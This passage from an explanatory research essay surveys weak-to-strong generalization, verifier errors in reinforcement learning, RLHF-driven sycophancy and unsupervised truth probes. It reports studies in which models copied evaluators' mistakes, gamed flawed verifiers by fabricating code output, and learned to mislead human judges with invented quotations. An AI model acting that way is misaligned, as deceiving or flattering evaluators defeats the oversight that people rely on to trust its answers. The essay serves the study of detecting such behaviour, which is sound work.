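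The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT replies people preferred. Students almost always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. On the preference task, which is closest to how developers train assistants, students usually recovered only about 10%.

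### Counting the copied mistakes

The researchers also measured agreement, which is how often the student gives the same answer as its supervisor. For yes-or-no questions, let w be the share that the supervisor gets right, c the share of its correct answers that the student repeats, and m the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. Then

student's accuracy = wc + (1 − w)(1 − m)

agreement = wc + (1 − w)m.

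A student agrees with its supervisor more often than it is right only if it repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Agreement minus accuracy is (1 − w)(2m − 1), where w is the supervisor's accuracy and m is the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. For example, suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, and the student repeats 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its mistakes. The student then agrees with the supervisor on 84.5% of questions and is right on 78.5%, which makes it 8.5 points more accurate than the supervisor even though it repeats most of the supervisor's mistakes.

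In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, student models usually agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. A student and its supervisor can agree on correct answers only as often as the supervisor is right, so these students must have shared some of their supervisors' mistakes. They may not have copied all of them, because the models learned from much the same text and a question that misleads one may mislead the other. To separate copied mistakes from the rest, one could train the student on correct labels instead and count how many of the same mistakes it still makes.

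Larger students shared fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to imitate. This seems to count against the idea that more capable models become better at simulating their supervisors, but there are two other possible explanations. Larger models know more of the answers, and their pretraining on text written largely by people gave them little practice at predicting the errors of small language models. The researchers warn that their results may be too optimistic, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say.

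The way accuracy changed during training is better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen the whole training set once. It apparently used its own knowledge at first and later learned to copy its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task. But finding that peak requires correct labels, and a developer who had enough of those could train on them directly.

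The researchers fine-tuned students on weak labels, then trained a linear probe on the students' activations using correct labels. The probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a probe on the original model and 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. It was also noticeably more accurate than the students' own answers. So a student can repeat mistakes while its activations contain the information needed to avoid them, as an evaluator simulator would. But the probe may have partly learned the task from the correct labels, which weakens this evidence.

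### Random errors wash out, predictable ones stay

When an evaluator makes occasional random errors, like the one who reversed one verdict in ten, the correct answer is still the best prediction of the label. But when the errors are predictable, a model predicts the labels better by copying the errors. For example, if a supervisor always says no when a question contains a double negative, more labels from that supervisor just give the model more examples of the error to learn from.

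An appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests this difference on science questions. The students were linear classifiers that read a language model's internal features, and each supervisor was a classifier that could use only some of the same features. A student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then trained students on correct labels that they had flipped at random until the labels were no more accurate than the supervisor's. These students became much more accurate than their labels. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy came out close to that supervisor's accuracy without the flips, so the student had learned to ignore the flips but still copied the supervisor's own mistakes.

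In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to each question in a sentence such as "I think this is correct." The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to producing an evaluator simulator, since the student learned to repeat the supervisor's opinion. But the student didn't have to work out that opinion, because it was in the prompt.

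### Making it easier to disagree

The researchers also added a second term to the loss, called an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the label contradicts it. Suppose the label is no, the student's answer is yes, and the second term makes up three quarters of the loss. The loss is then lowest when the student gives yes a probability of 0.75, so the student keeps its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding this term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It worked mainly by reducing the number of mistakes the student copied. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with its supervisor less often than it answered correctly, which on yes-or-no questions means that it repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

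The method helps only if the student already tends towards the truth. It slightly reduced accuracy when the student was not much larger than the supervisor. It also helped little when the question included the supervisor's opinion, with an average performance gap recovered (PGR) of only 0.046.

Training on unlabelled text improved results on the preference task. Before training the student on weak labels, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including rejected replies, without using the preference labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. The idea is that practice on relevant text makes the task more salient to the model, so fewer labels are needed to elicit it. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have revealed a little about what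 a good reply looks like.

### What newer theory and replications add

According to later theory, a student inherits only the supervisor's errors that it can represent. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on the supervisor.

They also show that a developer may be unable to tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Suppose three features, u, z and v, are each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. A supervisor answers 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. The table shows the average squared errors for two possible true answers.

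| True answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student does better than its supervisor in one case and worse in the other, but the questions, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers are the same in both. No amount of unlabelled data would show which case applies. Correct labels would, but nobody has them for an unresolvable question.

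The student filters out v because it cannot express it, which has little to do with honesty. A student that could use all three features would learn the supervisor's answer exactly. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) similarly finds that a strong model can correct some of its supervisor's errors no matter how closely it fits the labels, because of how the two models represent the task. If that is why students do better than their supervisors, the benefit could shrink as models learn to represent human mistakes.

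The number of weak labels also affects whether the student copies the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression with a teacher and a student of the same kind, and proves that the student beats the teacher only when the number of weak labels lies within a certain range. With fewer labels the student learns too little, and with more it inherits the teacher's noise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses simple image networks and finds that, when data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. Both results fit the earlier description-length argument that more labels of the same quality favour the rule that reproduces the errors.

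More labels from a flawed teacher don't always hurt the student, but they may not be enough for it to outperform the teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers a teacher that relies on misleading cues, such as the pasture in the background of most photographs of cows. If untypical examples, such as cows away from pasture, make up the same share of the teacher's training data and the data it labels for the student, the student always outperforms the teacher given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the gap between the shares grows. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident consistently helped across ten pairs of models.

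Experiments with language models also show that the kind of error matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and attributed part of the student's gain to the two models knowing different things. When they do, a student that would otherwise be right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. Gains were larger when the two models' mistakes were less alike. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that, in mathematics, strong models overfitted to their supervisors' wrong labels. Removing those labels could also do harm, because the remaining questions prepared the student poorly for hard problems. A method that improves both the labels and the questions recovered the whole gap for some models.

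*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a more recent experiment at Anthropic that recovered much more of the gap on a chat preference task. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and reached 0.97 after five days and about $18,000 of computing. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and corrects the supervisor's labels accordingly. Unlike a simulator, which would reproduce the evaluator's mistakes, this method models the evaluator in order to remove them.

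The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned the PGR. A developer whose questions can't be checked would have no such server. When the researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. So *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* shows that a student can recover nearly all of the gap, but not that anyone could find the right method when the correct answers are unknown.

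### Errors that a model can trigger

In these experiments, the supervisor labelled the questions before the student answered them, so the student couldn't influence the labels. In reinforcement learning, the model answers first and a verifier scores the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a verifier's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as containing a keyword. A systematic error is exploitable if it rewards wrong answers and the model's answers have that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

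Random errors leave the incentive intact. If an answer is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share n of correct ones, the expected reward is

f + (1 − f − n)p.

If an evaluator randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a model that is correct with probability p has its answer accepted with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. Training therefore still favors correct answers. When the evaluator's errors are systematic, a model can change how it answers so that more of its wrong answers are accepted, without becoming more accurate.

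In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that made different kinds of mistakes. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected final performance. The result was similar when the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The models stopped using that format and then learned normally.

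Wrongly accepted answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, it was soon accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving. The training method reinforces attempts that score above the average for the same problem, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt scores the same. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models also stopped improving early, although their reasoning remained mostly correct. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The models wrote code that they could not run and then made up its output.

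The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it made more errors.

None of this requires an evaluator simulator, which would predict the evaluator's judgment on a new question. These models acquired a habit that happened to be rewarded. The researchers built these errors into the verifier, but real verifiers have flaws of the same kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies wrong programs that pass the tests in an existing test suite. It also notes that rewards assigned at random can raise a model's score on a mathematics benchmark because of a quirk of the training algorithm, so improvement under flawed labels doesn't prove that the model has learned to discount the flaws.

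### Learning to agree

Human evaluators also make systematic errors. For example, they tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the original model to get high predicted rewards. Sharma and colleagues documented a resulting tendency to agree with users, called sycophancy, in several commercial assistants in 2023. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises their finding that, in existing comparison data, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

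Even a slight preference among evaluators for a wrong answer can train a model to give that answer most of the time. Suppose people choose a pleasing wrong answer over the correct one 60% of the time. In the standard model of such comparisons, the odds of choosing one answer are e raised to the difference between the two rewards, so the wrong answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. If these are the only two answers, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty multiplies the original odds of the wrong one by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, a model that originally gave the wrong answer 10% of the time would give it about 87% of the time after training.

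*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general account of this process. Broadly, training makes a model more sycophantic if the answers it already gives that endorse the user's view tend to get higher rewards than its other answers. The paper's remedy is to consider only models that agree with users no more than the original did, and choose the one closest to the fully trained model.

The behaviour persists in newer experiments, though training is not always its cause. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check users' answers to one-digit addition problems. Its rate of false agreement was 47.4% before they trained it with a reward that often favoured agreeing with wrong answers, and 47.9% afterwards. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied between 0.5 and 1.5, while the reward for rejecting it was 1. If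 the values were spread evenly, both choices earned the same reward on average, so little change would be expected. The experiment therefore doesn't test what a consistent bias in the reward would do. The figures also come from a small, older model, so they don't show how often current leading assistants behave this way.

A model of that size can almost certainly add single digits, so when it agrees with a wrong sum, it probably has the right answer and fails to report it. This makes sycophancy closer to evaluator simulation than most copied errors are. But "agree with the user" is a much simpler rule than "predict what the evaluator will accept", and it doesn't apply when the user hasn't stated a view. Agreeing may also sometimes be honest, since a user's opinion can be good evidence.

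### More convincing without being more correct

The best-known evidence that human feedback can teach models to mislead comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They also trained a coding model of the same size to write programs. People then judged answers to 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. They had three minutes to judge a story answer, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. Correct judgements earned them more money.

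For the story questions, one reward model was trained on general preferences between chatbot replies and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed two simple tests and 0 otherwise. The table shows the effects of training, and its last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
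|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. However, they invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

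In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the story experiments. During training, the reward models scored answers without access to the story. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. Since the model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, the main way to get a higher reward was to argue more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with general preferences, the model they trained gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

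They then gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but the original effect did not return. So missing information explains most of the difference in accuracy, but not why the effect disappeared.

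The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier research had not seen whole stories either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction. Their own check covers only one of the three settings and involved no human judges. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

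The story results are therefore poor evidence that the model is an evaluator simulator. A model that hasn't seen the relevant part of the story has no correct answer to withhold. It is bluffing, like the models in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment that called programs correct when they couldn't find the bug. When the model and its evaluator could both see the evidence, training made the answers more accurate. But we can't infer much from that about questions where the model has evidence that the evaluator can't understand.

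In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that the judges wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. It may have learned to predict how people check code. A simpler explanation is that its training rewarded passing two easy tests and the judges mostly wrote easy tests too, so a program that handles only simple inputs would pass both. The trained model's code was also harder to read, but it had to fit within 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense code. One could test whether such a model was predicting its judges by training copies with judges who overlook different kinds of bug, then checking whether each copy's mistakes on new kinds of program match what its own judges overlook.

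## What do methods pick up when truth has a more prominent rival?

A model that repeats its evaluator's mistake may or may not represent the correct answer internally. Researchers can look for that answer inside the model instead of relying on its reports. But this search can fail in the same way that training a reporter can. If something other than truth fits the examples equally well, researchers may find that instead.

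### How a probe reads truth

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number in one of these lists by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant.

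To train a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements they know are true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They usually take the activations at the end of the statement, when the model has processed all of it. They then adjust w and b until p is high for true statements and low for false ones, leaving the model unchanged. If we picture h as a point and w as an arrow, the probe measures how far the point lies along the arrow. When this distance separates true statements from false ones, researchers call the arrow a truth direction.

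In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe, with its thousands of weights, could find a pattern in anything. They replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Probes on this scrambled model ranked a true statement above a false one 50% to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Probes on the real model did so every time, so they were reading something the model had learned in pretraining.

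### A search that needs no labels

Nobody can use labels to train a probe on questions whose answers are unknown. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each question into two texts, one that answers yes and one that answers no, and records the model's activations on both. The most obvious difference between the two is the final word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts. It then looks for a probe that minimises the average over all questions of

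(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ is the probability that the probe gives to the "yes" text and p⁻ is the probability it gives to the "no" text.

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.1 give 0.65. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever of the two labelings was more accurate.

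Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets, their probe, which was trained without labels, had an average accuracy of 71.2%. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions answered wrongly. Most models were unaffected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the label-free probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have represented correct answers that it did not give. However, a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may have confused the model rather than misled it.

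Burns and colleagues argued that truth is a salient feature, meaning that models represent it prominently enough to make it easy to find. Sometimes a single pair of texts was enough to find it. They also tried a cruder method, which takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most (the first principal component). It reached 70.1% accuracy, though it doesn't explicitly require consistency.

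### Alice's opinion

The success of the cruder method suggests that contrast-consistent search may find whatever varies most within the pairs, which in these datasets happened to be truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued for this view in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

They first proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the letter z. Such a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with a z, and the reverse to all others. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. A second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. For any probe and any way of sorting questions into two groups, another probe has the same loss and sorts the questions that way.

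As with the honest reporter and the evaluator simulator, truth and its rivals fit the training objective equally well, though the objective here is a consistency condition instead of a match to labels. The proof again shows only that rival solutions exist. It doesn't show that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. What training finds depends on inductive bias.

The prominence of a feature could determine whether a probe finds it. Suppose that, after the averages are subtracted, the "yes" text of each pair has activations (t, 3a) and the "no" text has (−t, −3a). Here t is 1 if yes is correct and −1 if it is not, and a is 1 if a person named Alice would say yes and −1 if she would say no. Alice's opinion is then three times as prominent as the truth. A probe with weights (2, 0) responds only to the truth. It gives the two texts probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, for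 a loss of 0.014. A probe with weights (0, 2) responds only to Alice's opinion and gives probabilities of 0.998 and 0.002, for a loss of 0.000006. The truth probe could match that loss only with weights three times as large, so a procedure that starts with small weights and runs for a limited time is likely to settle on Alice's opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues produced this effect with film reviews and Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random. Methods that don't use labels then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes they produced sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes predicted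 Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matches the one in Alice's opinion, rather than a representation of her beliefs. Their third experiment rules this out because the prompt gave no opinion from Alice on the final text. It instead showed her answering example questions about the topics of short texts, always correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give and the rest predicted the right one, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. The other methods without labels mostly stayed accurate, so Alice's opinion was a weaker rival to the truth when the model had to infer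 it.

A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments. The activations therefore still encoded the truth, but the methods that used no labels did not find it.

Burns had hoped that only a few features would satisfy the consistency conditions, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026) offers some support for this view. It trained a probe to separate claims that people of a past era believed from claims they would have thought false, and the probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to that of a probe for truth. The model apparently has some representation of what others believe that is separate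 from its representation of what is true, and a search for consistent answers could find either.

### Models taught to answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give false answers in a known way, whereas adding a distracting opinion to a prompt does not make a model lie. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions. The training labels were correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error if it contained the name Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 31 + 25 = 56 and accepts 31 + 25 = 66.

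The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one, and only the test on Bob's questions can show which it learned.

Most probes from the middle layers learned to read the correct answer. In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On these test questions, a probe trained on Bob's own labels ranked true statements above false ones 53% of the time, while a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions did so 87% of the time. The best probe trained on easy questions reached 79%, which closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89% of the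 gap.

Probes from later layers sometimes predicted the model's wrong answer instead of the correct one. A developer who looked only at Alice's questions could not tell these probes from the ones that predicted the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best layer's. This rule avoided most of the problem here.

Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's. The principal-component method fell from 54% to 36%. These drops weaken the main attraction of methods without labels, which is that they can also learn from the hard questions. On one model, contrast-consistent search fell from 67% to slightly below zero when the researchers varied the wording of the prompts. The methods had worked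 better when the researchers kept the data uniform, which left fewer features other than truth to find.

These models also still had to compute the truth whenever Alice's name appeared. A model trained only on flawed labels might not represent the correct answer as clearly.

The research group EleutherAI tried to improve on these methods by also requiring that paraphrases of a statement get similar scores. Averaged over layers, the best version ranked statements correctly 64.8% of the time on the hardest test, compared with 63.0% for a very simple labelled probe and 61.1% for the principal-component method. The team called the experiments largely unsuccessful, but found that favouring directions with high variance helped. Requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite scores, the principle behind the original method, made the results worse on average.

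### Stress tests with more realistic rivals

Adding "Banana" to the end of a document is an artificial test, so Canavan and colleagues looked for rivals that a developer might meet in practice. In February 2026 they reported tests of a wider range of methods on versions of Llama 3.1 that had been pretrained but not trained as assistants. Some methods asked the model directly, or added example answers that the model had labelled itself over several rounds. Others trained probes with no labels, or with labels only for easy comparisons between two numbers. The researchers also combined the two kinds of probe and built ensembles, which add up the scores of many probes. The model always judged claims without writing out any reasoning first.

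Most of the tests of rival features used school mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. One of the two was chosen at random to carry a distinguishing mark, so the mark was unrelated to which solution was correct. In the sycophancy version, the mark was a statement in the prompt that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In the others, the solution had extra punctuation or was in the past or future tense.

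| Material | What the prompt asked for | Rival feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct solution | A professor's answer | Accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points |
| Mathematics | The correct solution | Extra punctuation | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Mathematics | The correct solution | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Political statements | Factual correctness | Political leaning | All methods except ensembles of principal components followed leaning more closely |
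| Online comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All methods except self-labelled examples followed toxicity about as closely, or more closely |

When the prompt asked for political leaning or toxicity instead, the methods mostly gave the right labels. They could target either feature only if it was the prominent one. Changing the question in the prompt was not enough to redirect them.

Canavan and colleagues explain the pattern by salience. In their account, a professor's opinion is more salient than punctuation, which is more salient than tense, and political leaning is more salient than accuracy. This is plausible, but they infer each feature's salience mainly from the damage it does, so these results can't also confirm the explanation. Work that measured salience separately gives better support. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, activations formed visible clusters around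 the added word or Alice's opinion, and in EleutherAI's experiments, variance was the ingredient that helped most.

Some of the results have other possible explanations. A professor is usually right about school mathematics, and the model had no way to know that this one was right only half the time. If it couldn't solve the problem without working through it, the professor's answer may have been its best estimate, in which case the methods reported its belief correctly. Likewise, a model with 8 billion parameters can easily tell which side political claims favour, but it may not know whether many of them are accurate, and truth can't be prominent in a model that doesn't know it. Neither explanation applies to the film reviews, where the text showed whether the reviewer liked the film.

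Attempts to repair the methods had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the subtraction step, which removes only the most salient difference within each pair, and the next most salient may not be knowledge. It proposes sorting similar pairs into clusters and subtracting the averages within each cluster. Canavan and colleagues found that this made no appreciable difference when the rival was a professor's opinion. Their ensembles performed better with some rivals but did not work reliably.

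They also tested what happens when nearly all the training examples have the same label, as they would if a developer were looking for rare sabotage. When 99% or 100% of the command sequences in the training data were safe, no method that learned from them ranked safe sequences above malicious ones more than 75% of the time. The probe trained on comparisons of numbers avoided this problem because its training data included no command sequences.

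On the mathematics problems, probes trained only on wrong solutions did at least as well as probes trained on a balanced set, while probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse. This difference is hard to explain, and salience alone does not predict it. If every training solution is wrong, every text that accepts a solution is false and every text that rejects one is true, so subtracting the averages should remove truth along with the final word.

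### Confidence where no answer exists

The mixture of mathematics and political opinions, on which every method without task labels scored below 60%, tests whether a method can recognise that a question has no correct answer. If G is the set of scores for mathematics and P is the set for opinions, the measure that Canavan and colleagues used is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²],

where Var is the variance and μ is the average score.

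They conclude that the methods are about as confident about political values as about checkable sums. That is true of the prompts with self-labelled examples, which separated right from wrong solutions well but also gave confident scores to opinions. For other methods, the last term in the formula makes the result harder to interpret. If both sets have a variance of 1 but their average scores are 2 apart, the result is 25% instead of 50%, even if the method has only learned to tell mathematics from politics. Contrast-consistent search did roughly that. As in the earlier experiments, it failed to find truth because the type of question was more prominent than whether the answer was correct.

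### One truth direction or many?

If models represent truth in the same way everywhere, a probe trained on checkable questions could also work on uncheckable ones. Early probes failed on negated sentences, which suggested that models do not represent truth so consistently. Bao and colleagues found that the consistency depends on the model. Probes trained on plain statements beat chance on the negated versions for none of six topics with Llama 2 7B, but for all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. A probe can beat chance without being very accurate, but probes on Llama 3.1 8B also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to exam questions. Bao and colleagues caution that such probes may capture the overlap between truth and widely accepted belief. A probe like that would fail on the questions where widely accepted belief is wrong.

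The layer a probe is trained on also affects what it learns. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes ranked negated sentences almost exactly backwards. They may have learned something like "this city and this country belong together", which gives the wrong answer whenever the sentence contains "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both forms.

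Probes trained on simpler statements did poorly on harder ones at every layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country. On lists of five cities, it ranked statements correctly 57% of the time, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 82%, so the model had usable information about the longer lists that the first probe didn't detect. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question, but it also made probes trained on arithmetic transfer better to facts.

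Probes can also fail when the topic changes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions also worked on other such sets, but probes trained on biology or mathematics mostly worked only on their own subject. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports the same separation in five models, where the directions for science questions, biology and common misconceptions were mostly close to perpendicular.

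Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that such results don't rule out a general truth direction. A model's activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, but the usual measure of the angle between two probes gives equal weight to thousands of others along which they barely vary. When Ying and colleagues corrected for this, the angle almost perfectly predicted how well one probe would do on the other's data. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's data.

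To test for sycophancy, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched, they counted its new answer as a lie. Probes for ordinary truth detected these lies only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some of the switches may have been sincere, but a probe trained on sycophancy itself separated the answers counted as lies from the rest almost perfectly, so the model represented the difference. Training the model as an assistant seems to have made transfer from ordinary truth to sycophancy harder. Probes for four kinds of ordinary truth detected sycophancy 74% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 62% in the chat version.

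A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each, but Azizian and colleagues found that training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem. The main difference is that they tested the probe on a task they had left out of the mixture. Their test is the relevant one for unresolvable questions, because developers cannot label those questions for the training set.

Easy labels can also teach a probe something narrower than truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers that use only the wording of each statement. Wording alone can't explain most of the transfer. In one case the classifier scored 50% and the probes 96% and 99%. The exception is transfer from statements of the form "x is larger than y" to "x is smaller than y". The wording classifier got every answer wrong there, presumably because it had learned to call a statement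 true when the first number was larger. The probe on Llama 2 13B was right only 7% of the time, and the one on Llama 2 70B only 55%. Canavan and colleagues trained their easy probe on the same kind of comparison, which may be part of why it worked so much better on the larger of their two models.

### From a probe to a reporter

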